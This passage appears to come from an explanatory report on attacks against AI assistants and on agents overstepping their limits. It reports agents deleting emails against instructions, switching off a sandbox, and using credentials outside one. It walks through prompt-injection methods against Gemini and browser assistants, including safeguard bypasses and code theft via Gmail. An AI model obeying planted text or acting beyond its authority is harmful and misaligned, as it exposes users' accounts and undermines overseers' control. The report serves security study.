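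When Yair tried delayed tool invocation again, Gemini refused every time, though he doesn't say how many times he tried. This is useful evidence from outside Google that its earlier fixes worked against the attack they were built for. They did not stop a new attack he named *Fake Context Alignment*, in which a user's "yes" could count as consent to something the user had not understood. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* treats the study as a test of Google's defences and concludes that they did not hold.

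### What Yair got Gemini to do

SafeBreach reports that Yair could repeat most of the earlier demonstrations with this method. Gemini operated connected windows, a boiler and lights. It also opened web addresses, which would again let an attacker estimate the phone's location or start a download.

The Zoom attack also worked, but it needed more preparation than before. Gemini now checked outside addresses against Google's Safe Browsing list and refused to open those it considered unsafe or did not recognise. Yair got past this with an address on a trusted domain that redirected the phone to Zoom. The phone joined the meeting and streamed video without asking the user to confirm. He set up the redirect for the test phone only, by pointing SafeBreach's domain at a local server instead of the company's real website. The demonstration shows that Gemini would follow such a redirect, but a real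 attacker would also need a site that Google's list accepted, which Yair thinks is easy to get.

The earlier research got Gemini to send out meeting titles or email subjects in a web address, but he does not report doing this. He does mention that Gemini seemed to reject even trusted addresses if they had extra parameters, a common way to pass data to a site. He doesn't connect the two, but Google may have made this kind of leak harder even though Gemini still opened the browser.

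Gemini could also report messages that nobody had sent. In one demonstration, it announced a WhatsApp message from a named person that asked the user to upload research documents to a shared folder. In another, the attacker did not need to know any names, because Gemini attributed the fake message to someone whose real notification was already waiting. A fake message is a false answer rather than an unrequested action, but a driver who hears it in the assistant's usual voice has little reason to doubt it. Yair argues that attackers could deceive millions of people this way without researching any of them. He did not test that claim, which depends on how many people have Gemini read their notifications aloud.

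SafeBreach lists the fake messages as new since the first study, along with two other results. Gemini saved a false memory that the user's name was Danny, and it scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 p.m. Unlike the earlier attacks, these changes lasted after the conversation ended. Gemini's long-term memory is tied to the user's Google account, so a false memory planted through a phone could affect its answers on a tablet, a computer or a smart speaker. Yair presumably chose a wrong name because it does little harm. The daily task is more worrying, because Gemini would read new messages from strangers every evening without being asked again.

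The first study had not made Gemini save memories or schedule recurring actions. Nassi and colleagues explained at the time that they did not demonstrate memory poisoning because Rehberger had already done so. Yair later added that their technique had failed to do either, and he suspected that Google checked these features more strictly. Both explanations can be true, but if there was a stricter check, the 2026 result is more significant because the new method got past it.

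SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026, more than six months after Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that its improved classifier had mitigated the attacks. According to SecurityWeek, SafeBreach wanted to raise awareness of prompt injection and encourage stronger defences. Google made the change on its own servers, so users did not need to install an update. Users who do not want to rely on the classifier can disconnect Utilities or, according to The Hacker News, withdraw the Google app's permission to read and reply to notifications.

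### How far to trust the two studies

The attacks almost certainly worked. The researchers filmed them, and Google, which had reason to dispute them, changed its product in response to both reports. Among security experts outside the team, Schneier called the calendar study "really good research on practical attacks" in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants*. Rehberger told WIRED that the attacks might take some effort to carry out but showed how serious the problem could be. He is not neutral, since the team had built on his technique.

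Neither study gives a success rate, so it is much less clear how reliably the attacks worked. A language model can respond differently to the same input, and a video of one success doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Unreliability would matter less to an attacker who can message thousands of people than to one with a single target, such as a stalker who gets one good chance to start a Zoom call. The researchers also used their own accounts and devices and knew what they were trying to trigger. Real users might not say thanks, might ask about their meetings differently, or might notice a strange title in the list and delete it.

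TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* identifies Yair as the head of a research team at SafeBreach. The company sells security products, and alarming findings are good publicity for it. Two of the calendar paper's three authors were at universities, but the notification study comes from SafeBreach alone. This is a reason to discount phrases such as "effectively infinite" and the talk of millions of victims, but a poor reason to doubt the demonstrations, because Google confirmed a fix when it could have rejected them.

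Neither technique has a known victim. For the calendar attacks, the evidence for this comes largely from Google, which runs the servers and is in the best position to look. For the notification attacks, TechRepublic reports that SafeBreach's researchers found no evidence of real-world use, but they could not search Google's records, so this is weaker evidence than a search by Google would be. Some attacks would also have been hard for victims to recognise. A user would probably notice a window opening by itself, but might just close an unfamiliar web page that appeared after they thanked the assistant.

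## Browser assistants that act on web pages, emails and posts

In the Gemini attacks, a stranger's text could trigger only actions that Google had built a component for, such as deleting a meeting or opening an app. A browser assistant can do much more, because it reads whatever page is open and can click and type on it. It can therefore use almost any website, including those where the user is signed in. Someone who plants text in a social network comment may be able to make the assistant send messages from the user's accounts.

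Some browser assistants are complete browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas, which launched in October 2025. Others are additions to an existing browser, such as Anthropic's extension Claude in Chrome and the assistants that Google and Microsoft put into Chrome and Edge. An earlier OpenAI agent browsed the web in a remotely hosted browser. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* explains that Atlas moved the agent into the user's own browser. That browser holds the *cookies* that websites use to identify logged-in users.

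The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that a browser assistant has no credentials of its own and works inside sessions the user has already opened. If an attacker misuses it, a company's security team sees an employee's account reading mail and opening files as usual, with no suspicious login.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers keep websites apart with a rule called the *same-origin policy*, which dates from the mid-1990s. An *origin* is the combination of a page's protocol, domain name and port number, so it usually corresponds to one website. A script from one origin can't read pages from another unless the other site allows it. This prevents a dubious page in one tab from reading the balance on a bank's page in another.

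The policy restricts reading data from other sites more than it restricts sending requests to them. A page can still make the browser send a request to another site, and if the browser attaches the user's cookies, that site may treat the request as the user's own. This attack is called *cross-site request forgery*. Websites stop it by putting a secret token in their own forms that a page from another origin can't read and so can't copy.

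Even with a browser assistant running, the same-origin policy stops scripts on a hostile page from reading the bank's tab. But the assistant moves between tabs as the user does, and can read a page in one and type into a page in another. Anti-CSRF tokens don't help either, because the assistant fills in the site's real form. The policy was designed on the assumption that only the user would carry information between sites, and people don't normally take orders from text on a web page. If the assistant follows a hostile page's instructions, it can read the balance in the bank's tab and bring it back to that page.

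### Comet and the one-time code

Chaikin and Sahib published an early demonstration in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. They work for Brave, a browser company that was building its own assistant, and they found the flaw in Comet while comparing the two assistants. The user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarize the page. One comment contained an instruction planted behind a spoiler tag. The assistant then took four actions.

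1. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and read their email address.
2. It used the address to request a login code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was signed in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

With those two items, the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account without the user doing anything after clicking the button. A code sent by email proves only that someone can read the mailbox, which the assistant could do. Chaikin and Sahib question whether an assistant summarising a Reddit discussion needs to be able to open email at all.

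Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity had a first fix on 27 July, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. Brave's tests on 13 August suggested that the flaw was gone, and Brave published the details on 20 August. Further tests then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack. The people who find a flaw can be wrong about whether it has been fixed, because their retests cover only the versions of the attack that they try.

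That October, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (Chaikin and Sahib) reported two more routes for prompt injection. Comet's assistant could take instructions from text in a screenshot that was barely visible to a person. In another browser, Fellou, asking the assistant to go to a website made the browser send the page's text to the model, even if the user hadn't requested a summary. Willison (2025) noted at the time that it was not clear whether either company had fixed its flaw.

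### How data moves through a browser assistant

The security firm Trail of Bits attacked several browser assistants and, in January 2026, published a general account of how such attacks work, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides the assistant's surroundings into four kinds of zone and classifies attacks by how data moves between them. The zones are the chat, including the assistant's working memory; the servers of the company that runs the model; each website that holds the user's private data; and the rest of the internet.

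| Class | Where the data goes | What Trail of Bits got an assistant to do |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the internet into the chat | Claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, after reading a planted document |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From the user's websites into the chat | Work out the user's location from personalised search results |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat into the user's websites or browser | Log the user in to an account that belonged to the attacker |
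| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat to the internet | Open a web address that contained details from the conversation |

The third example may look harmless, but a user who doesn't notice the switch could enter private information into the attacker's account.

Most of these movements are also part of normal use. Every summary of a web page brings outside text into the chat, and every question about the user's email brings in private data (which also goes to the company running the model, with or without an attacker). Injection alone can only mislead the user. If the assistant can also send data out, injection can leak the conversation, and if it can fetch data from the user's accounts as well, injection can leak that too. The Comet attack used all four classes. The Reddit comment entered the chat, and the assistant fetched the email address and code from the user's accounts, typed the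 address into Perplexity's login page, and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit.

Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to assistants. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. The assistant could send requests anywhere if the list were empty, and only to the listed origin if there were one. If there were two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody could tell which source had influenced the model. Under this rule, Comet could not have gone from the Reddit post to the user's Perplexity account or Gmail.

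The rule would also block much of what people want from a browser assistant. A user who asks it to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X usually needs it to visit a second website. The rule would still miss some attacks that stay within one site. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a stranger sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or of the last message, the assistant leaked the names of contacts or parts of other messages, and it could send them out through Instagram's chat. The hostile message, the private data and the chat all had the same origin, so the proposed rule would have allowed a leak by that route.

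Trail of Bits doesn't name the products it attacked because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has fixed these flaws. The firm also warns that many such browsers run on versions of Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, that are weeks or months behind on security patches. An attacker who gets an assistant to open a hostile page could therefore also use ordinary browser exploits against the user.

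### A newsletter sign-up and an Amazon order

The widest set of demonstrations so far came from Zenity, the firm behind the Amazon order described earlier. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, its co-founder Michael Bargury and its researcher Stav Cohen presented attacks on Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) reports over 20 flaws, and NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* reports around 20. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* sorts the findings into six families without giving a total. Most of the attacks work because the assistant merges the user's request and the planted text into a single plan, a weakness Zenity calls *intent collision*.

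Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes the two attacks on OpenAI's browser. In the first, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter from a thread on X. The researchers had planted a comment under the post that led Atlas to a website they had built. From there Atlas went to WhatsApp Web, where the user was signed in. It read the contact list and sent every contact a phishing message, which required no flaw in WhatsApp.

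According to The Indian Express, the message included a request for each contact to sign up for the newsletter too, so the attack could spread from one victim to the next like a computer worm. It would spread automatically only among people who also had a vulnerable assistant handle the sign-up. For everyone else, it was a phishing message from someone they knew, which is more convincing than one from a stranger.

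To defend against this, Atlas checked pages for signs of hostility, filtered for injected instructions, judged whether the user meant to act on a sensitive site, and had a rule to ask the user before sending a message. All of these defences relied on a model's judgement, and the researchers got past each one. Atlas displayed a red ribbon to mark WhatsApp as a sensitive site, but still sent the messages while the ribbon was red.

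OpenAI had also limited what the agent could do. According to a help page quoted by Futurism, it could not run code in the browser, download files, or access saved passwords or the computer's file system. Those limits may well have prevented worse attacks, but this one only required the agent to open pages, read them and type, which a browser assistant has to be able to do. Atlas's "logged out mode", in which the agent worked without the user's accounts (Fortune, 2025), would probably have stopped the attack. In that mode the agent could not have sent the messages, but it also could not have done any task that needed a login.

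The Amazon attack began with the same kind of comment and request. Besides filling the cart, Atlas changed the delivery address to the attacker's. It stopped at the final purchase button every time, and after a couple of days of trying, the researchers concluded that this limit sat in ordinary code, where no argument could move it. Only then did they turn to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which placed the order. (Rufus then announced that an Xbox would arrive on Monday, although the order was for a tablet.)

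Rufus received a plain request from a signed-in customer's account and did what Amazon designed it to do, without having read any planted text. OpenAI's limit also worked as designed, since Atlas never pressed the button, but the user needed protection from a purchase, however it was made. OpenAI would find that hard to guarantee because it doesn't control the other ways shops let people buy, including assistants they haven't added yet. Amazon could do more about this particular gap, for example by making customers confirm Rufus's orders on another device.

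Zenity calls both attacks "0-click", which usually means the victim does nothing. Here the victim had to ask Atlas for something that involved a thread on X containing the attacker's comment, so the attacks are closer to what Nassi and colleagues call "1/2-click". Zenity says an attacker can deal with this by commenting on popular posts and waiting. That would make it easier to reach a victim, but Zenity gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many ordinary requests involving such a post would lead Atlas to send messages or place an order.

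### Claude, Comet, Gemini and Edge

Zenity considers Atlas the best protected browser assistant it has tested, and some attacks on other products went further. In one, a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize an inbox that contained one hostile email. The attack copied the user's Gmail, shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains that the extension could do more damage than Atlas partly because it has a tool for running JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports that, to take over the Slack and X accounts, the attacker requested sign-in codes or password resets and the agent collected the codes from Gmail, much as Comet had done in Brave's demonstration.

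Zenity reports that this worked even in the mode where Claude asks before it acts. A confirmation step only helps if the user can tell what they are approving, and the overview doesn't describe what the user saw. Still, the claim is a reason not to assume that this mode will always prevent unrequested actions.

The attack on Comet began with a calendar invitation. When the user asked the assistant to accept it, the assistant read files on the user's computer and sent them to the attacker. A second version took over the user's whole 1Password vault through the password manager's extension, which the user had left unlocked. Zenity first published these findings in March 2026. Perplexity had responded by blocking the assistant's access to local files in code, the same kind of limit that held at Amazon's purchase button. Zenity then got around the block twice. Instructions hidden in content can't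 override a limit enforced in code, but the limit must cover every route to the files to protect them.

Three of the assistants could reach *localhost*, the address a computer uses to connect to itself. Programmers often run tools there with few protections. Through such tools, Comet and Gemini in Chrome gave the attacker control of the whole machine, and Copilot in Edge corrupted a database. Most people don't run these tools, so the risk from these attacks falls mainly on developers.

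Another type of attack planted false entries in the browser's history, which the assistant later read and took as facts about the user. In these attacks, Gemini deleted live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private source code repository. Like the false memory that Yair planted in Gemini, these entries remain after the visit that created them, until the user clears the history.

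Zenity sells security for AI agents and announced $125 million in new funding in the week of the conference (Zenity, 2026), so it had an incentive to make its findings sound alarming. But Brave and Trail of Bits had reached similar results. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that another security firm, LayerX, got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials in June 2026.

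### The vendors' replies

Zenity reported the Atlas attacks on 11 January 2026, just under three weeks after OpenAI described how its automated attacker searched for such weaknesses. On 17 February OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments". Zenity Labs says there is no patch, and SecurityWeek also describes the flaws as unpatched. But an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED, in a statement quoted by The Indian Express, that the company had "deployed an update to address the issue" earlier in the year and strengthened the protections in Atlas.

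Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may have stopped these particular attacks, while Zenity argues that an assistant that reads the open web and acts in the user's accounts will remain vulnerable to similar ones. Zenity's timeline lists no retest after February, and OpenAI has not shown that the original attacks now fail. Outsiders cannot resolve this by testing Atlas itself, because OpenAI was due to shut the browser down on 9 August, days after Zenity's talk. OpenAI had announced the shutdown in July, before the talk, along with a Chrome extension and more browsing features in the ChatGPT app. It says the stronger protections carry over to the app, so tests of the app would be more informative now.

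Anthropic received the reports on Claude in Chrome in December 2025 and January 2026 and classed them as "informative", a label companies typically give to reports they find useful but don't intend to treat as a flaw. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (2026) reports that some of the five vendors issued patches and others said the behaviour was intended. The second answer has some merit, since the assistant was using its features as designed and the company has no single faulty line of code to correct. But it doesn't help a user whose Google Drive is now accessible to someone else.

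### Forged commands

Some of the flaws that researchers found in browser assistants in 2026 let another program forge the user's commands. To a user, the results look the same as when an assistant misreads content, but these unrequested actions are not evidence of misreading. In September Gal Weizman of the firm Forever Security showed that one malicious extension, once installed, could take over the assistants in five products, including Chrome, Comet and Claude in Chrome. The extension intercepted traffic and sent the assistant complete instructions of its own, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. Some of the demonstrations reached files and sensors, The Hacker News reports in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026). Claude's extension had related problems. A flaw disclosed in May let another extension with no declared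 permissions give Claude commands, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, reported a further one in July. The security firm Koi found that a website could also give Claude commands, through the extension's messaging channel. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have followed the forged commands, because they arrived as instructions from the user. Programmers can fix such flaws in the ordinary way, by checking who sent the command, and Google and Microsoft have issued patches for Weizman's attack.

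### Coding tools with browsers inside them

On 29 October 2026, Forever Security reported more flaws, in the browsers built into five coding tools. In three of them, OpenAI's Codex, Microsoft's VS Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop, a local file that the developer opened could read the rest of the disk, including keys and cloud credentials. The assistant only offered the link that the developer clicked, so these are closer to ordinary browser flaws. A fourth tool, GitHub Copilot, could display a false web address.

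The vendors again disagreed about whether they had anything to fix. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project before opening it. Weizman replied that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tool is useless otherwise. Anthropic did accept a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on the day of publication.

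In the fifth tool, Cursor, the agent did misread content. A web page showed the developer a harmless-looking button with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer approved with one keypress. Cursor's *sandbox*, a restricted area that keeps programs away from the rest of the computer, blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off, which nothing on the page had told it to do, and tried again. This time the command opened the calculator app. A real attacker could have started any program. The attack doesn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October. Weizman says that in other recent research he has seen agents bypass their safeguards without asking permission.

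## Assistants that act on their own initiative

Cursor's agent took its command from an attacker's web page, but it switched off the sandbox without prompting from the page. Agents also overstep when everything they have read is harmless. The risk is greater when an agent starts work by itself, because its user may not be there to notice.

### How an agent comes to do too much

Overreach often occurs when a user states a goal but leaves out its limits. Jones and colleagues describe an instruction as an imperfect proxy for what the user wants. A complete instruction would have to list every constraint, which would defeat the purpose of using ordinary language. The agent therefore has to infer the limits, and may treat any step towards the goal as permitted. Consistent with this, Qu and colleagues found that their coding agents stopped overstepping when the prompt spelled out their permissions.

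Users leave such gaps in two ways, which Jones and colleagues call *underspecification* and *delegation of control*. A request to "delete the old reports" is underspecified because it doesn't say which reports count as old. A user who writes "free up disk space however you like" delegates control by letting the assistant decide how to do it. Clearer wording would help in the first case, but in the second the user has chosen not to think about the details.

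An agent can also lose a limit that the user did state. A model's context has a maximum size, so in a long session the surrounding software may replace older material with a summary, which is called *context compaction*. If the summary omits "ask me before deleting anything", the model chooses its next action as if the user had never said it. The risk grows with each compaction. If each one had a 95% chance of keeping the instruction (an invented figure), independently of the others, the instruction would have a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of surviving ten.

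Sometimes the agent takes on a task that a sender meant for the human. The Phi-3 email assistant described earlier did this when it tried to confirm attendance at a team event. Much office email asks the reader to approve, book or pay for something, so agents have many opportunities to do this. Harmless pop-ups can also distract phone agents, although *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured unfinished tasks rather than extra actions.

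Training may make all of this worse. Developers train agents partly by rewarding finished tasks. Suppose a run earns 1 if the agent finishes and 0 if it stops to ask. An agent that finishes by using a password nobody offered it earns 1, so training encourages it to do the same again. A developer can subtract a penalty *c* for overstepping, but this works only when the grader notices. If the grader notices with probability *q*, the expected reward for overstepping is

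1 − *qc*,

and stopping is the better choice only if *qc* is greater than 1. A grader that catches a quarter of the cases would need a penalty of more than 4, four times the reward for finishing. Real training is more complicated, and Jones and colleagues did not test whether it causes the behaviour they found, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

### An inbox that an agent cleared too soon

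In February 2026, OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage a user's email and calendar, deleted more than 200 emails from the main inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab who was trying it out. According to TechBriefly (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. It had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her main one.

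In a post on X dated 23 February, Yue said she couldn't use her phone to stop the agent and had to run to her Mac mini. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post.

She blamed context compaction. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, so the context filled up and compaction dropped the instruction to wait. Another user on X suggested that she had left the agent with standing instructions to be proactive. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply that she had deleted all of those instructions she could find, but might have missed something. Both explanations could be right, since a leftover instruction to be proactive would have had more effect once the instruction to wait was gone.

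Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". If the test inbox never filled the context, weeks of good behaviour there were no evidence of what the agent would do after a compaction. The mistake is easy to make because such a long run of good behaviour looks convincing.

The case is well documented by the standards of such accidents. Yue gave a first-hand account, she understands the technology, and she had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her. The cause is less certain, because the diagnosis is her own and she said she hadn't worked all of it out. Accounts of the damage also differ. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that the agent tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California,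 told the Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. TechBriefly's figure lies between the two.

Yue's request for confirmation was only a sentence in the model's context, so it worked only while the model could read it and gave it enough weight. A check in the software between the model and the mailbox would have held each deletion for approval, regardless of what the summary left out. The limit that kept Atlas from pressing Amazon's purchase button appears to have been such a check. OpenClaw's agent afterwards wrote an apology and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but that promise can be lost in the same way as the original instruction unless the software stores it permanently.

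### Searching for harmless requests that go wrong

Accidents like Yue's don't show how widespread the weakness is. Jones and colleagues looked for it with AutoElicit, which searches for innocent requests that lead screen-operating agents to do harm. They count a behaviour only if it is unsafe, departs from what the user intended and arises without any malicious text. To exclude slips such as a misplaced click, they look for signs in the agent's written reasoning that it meant to take the harmful step. They accept that this reasoning may not accurately record how the model reached its decision.

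The search starts from ordinary tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that use computers.

1. A language model proposes a harm that could plausibly occur during the task, and rewords the request slightly to make it more likely.
2. Three other models judge the new wording. It has to resemble something a user might write, have a safe interpretation, and not ask for the harm.
3. The agent carries out the request, and another model checks its actions for harm.
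4. If the agent did no harm, a model rewords the request in light of what happened, and the agent tries again. This can go on for ten rounds.

The researchers built 361 starting requests from 66 tasks. For two of the agents, Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's Operator, they first ran each original task five times and kept only the tasks in which no harm occurred. They also tried a random sample of 120 requests on Claude Opus 4.5, which cost more to run. GPT-5 did the rewording for the results below.

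| Agent | Type of task | Starting requests | Led to harm | High or critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Operating system | 109 | 72.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Several apps | 194 | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Operator | Operating system | 136 | 81.6% | 13.2% |
| Operator | Several apps | 171 | 67.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Operating system | 60 | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several apps | 60 | 86.7% | 15.3% |

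These rates are high because the system kept rewording each request until it led to harm or the rounds ran out. Between 69% and 86% of the successes needed at least one rewording. The table therefore gives the share of starting points from which repeated rewording can lead to harm, not the share of ordinary requests that end in harm. It also doesn't show that Opus was worse than Haiku, because the researchers didn't filter the two models' tasks in the same way.

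The automatic judge also overreported harm. When three researchers checked runs that it had flagged, they confirmed harm in 79.5%. If that share applied equally to Haiku's runs, its 72.5% would fall to about 58%. The gap was wider in some of the most severe cases. For Opus 4.5 on one set of operating-system tasks, the judge reported harm from 93.3% of the starting requests, and the researchers confirmed it for 56.7%. The judge made fewer mistakes when it marked runs as harmless. The researchers agreed with 98% of the 50 such runs they checked.

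Jones and colleagues gave seven other agents 117 requests that had caused confirmed harm with Haiku or Opus, running each request three times. Depending on the agent, between 35.0% and 53.8% of the requests caused harm at least once. Nobody had reworded the requests to suit these agents, so at least part of the weakness is common to many models.

The harmful runs shared some patterns. For example, vague requests to clean up led to deletions that were far too broad. When the user hadn't mentioned a limit, agents did not reliably preserve data, keep changes small or use as little access as possible, all of which a careful human assistant would usually do without being told.

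AutoElicit shows that it is not hard to find wordings of innocent requests that can lead an assistant to cause trouble. A machine tuned these wordings to have that effect, so a sceptic could say the requests are no longer innocent. But users of a popular product phrase their requests in millions of ways, and some will use a bad wording by accident. How often this happens is unknown, and the models in the main experiments date from 2025.

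### What the developers report about newer models

Developers now publish their own findings on this behaviour in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model about as well behaved as Opus 4.8 but said that it still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" to achieve what the user wanted. One would expect this pattern if training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly.

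Later models seem to do better. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) describes the model as much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside its limits. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a separate test in which the agent could solve most tasks only by leaving a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

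OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports a similar improvement. In realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take more access than it needed. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* says the comparison was with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and adds that Astra was more likely to stay within its authorised scope.

The two companies have an interest in reporting progress, though they also disclosed the earlier problems. Their claims are mostly comparisons with older models, which don't show how often an agent will delete something important. A user needs to know that rate when deciding whether to let an agent manage an inbox unsupervised.

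### Starting work without a request

A proactive agent starts without a message from the user. Usually, ordinary software watches a clock or a source of events, such as an inbox. At the set time, or when a message arrives, the software combines the user's standing instructions, any saved memories and the new material into a context and passes it to the model, which then acts as it would after a request. The daily task that Yair planted in Gemini ran on a schedule. Some research systems also try to judge from the user's activity whether help would be welcome, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* cites one that combines this with long-term memory.

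Assistants that act on their own initiative don't need the user's question and reply, which the Gemini attacks depended on. If an agent runs whenever an email arrives, anyone who knows the address can start it whenever they choose. A sender can also start it by accident.

Proactive agents also have more trouble telling what the user authorised. An agent asked for a summary can compare an email's demands with that request, but a proactive agent has only a standing instruction, which may be months old. If a user wrote "keep my inbox tidy" in March, the agent has to decide whether that covers deleting a contract that arrives in October.

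Often nobody is watching when an agent decides to act, because people set up these agents to work while they sleep, drive or sit in meetings. The agent could ask for approval, but then the work would stop until the user came back, which gives users a reason to turn off approval requests. Yue noticed what her agent was doing and reached the computer while it was still running. If this had happened at three in the morning, she would probably not have found out until she saw that emails were missing from her inbox.

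### When a seller influences the agent's advice

Proactive agents also have more freedom to decide what to suggest. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, published in October 2026, tests whether a seller can exploit that freedom by planting directions in its material. Unlike the overreach described so far, this is an attack. It works through the agent's discretion to personalise advice and offer help, without giving the agent any new powers.

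Simulated users delegated a choice among three products to an agent running on GPT-5, which could look up the users' requirements and preferences. The seller could write only the material attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user. The attack tried to influence which product the agent put forward, the personal reasons it gave, and the follow-up help it offered. Six models played the user, each in 144 cases per condition. The table shows the averages across those models, first with neutral material and then with the attack.

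| Test environment | Agent recommended the product | User approved it | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARE, where the agent can read the user's notes | 42.9% → 99.8% | 9.5% → 86.9% | 77.4 points |
| TGL, where the system decides when to wake the agent | 47.5% → 95.6% | 15.9% → 62.8% | 47.0 points |
| ProPerSim, where the system retrieves memories of the user | 36.0% → 73.5% | 27.0% → 60.6% | 33.7 points |

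The agent recommended the product more often, but that doesn't explain the whole rise. In PARE, users approved 21.9% of the recommendations that the agent made with neutral material. At that rate, recommending the product in 99.8% of cases would have produced an approval rate of about 22%. The actual figure was 86.9%, so most of the gain came from the case the agent made for the product. In ProPerSim, users had already approved 72.6% of recommendations, and the same calculation gives 0.735 × 72.6%, or about 53%, out of an actual 60.6%. There, most of the gain came from recommending the product more often. (The calculation is rough, because the attack also changed which cases led to a recommendation.)

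The difference probably comes from how the agent behaved without an attack. In ProPerSim, the memory system already gave the agent facts about the user, and the agent used them in its recommendations. In PARE, the agent almost never used such facts until the seller's material directed it to.

Personal reasons contributed most to the attack's success. With GPT-5 playing both agent and user in PARE, directions that only promoted the product led to approval in 43.8% of cases. Adding personal reasons raised this to 79.9%, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34.0%. Combining all three led to approval in 88.2% of cases. The seller had no access to the user's private information but benefited from it because the agent used it on the seller's behalf.

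The simulated users rejected every replayed proposal whose product configuration didn't match their needs, however long the text was. The attack also worked less well for products that were worse than their rivals. In a smaller test with conversations of up to five exchanges, full approval rose from 8% to 24%, but with only 25 tasks, that is an increase from two to six.

Real people might be more suspicious or less attentive than these models, so the percentages can't predict what human buyers would do. The users also made the final choice, and the agent offered follow-up help but didn't carry any of it out.

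The study is relevant to the confirmation step because a user who approves a purchase often knows little about it beyond what the agent has said. If a seller has influenced the agent's advice, the user's approval is no longer an independent check. A log would show nothing wrong with the purchase, because the user authorised it.

### What a filter for hostile text cannot catch

Many defences against unrequested actions scan what the agent reads for planted instructions. Such a filter might well catch the seller's directions, but it could have correctly found no planted instructions in Yue's inbox and still not have prevented the deletions. In AutoElicit, the text that led to harm came from the user, whose instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

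Prompt injection tests also miss these cases, since scoring like that of Zhao and colleagues excludes harm that an agent causes on its own initiative. A product could therefore have an attack success rate of 0% and still be unsafe to give unsupervised access to a mailbox.

OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model, which *Path to Astra* lists as different routes to serious cyber harm. Unauthorised actions can occur without a malicious user. OpenAI monitors both what an Astra agent does and its reasoning. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitor checks for signs that an agent is working outside the user's instructions, such as destructive changes nobody requested, and can pause or stop the agent.

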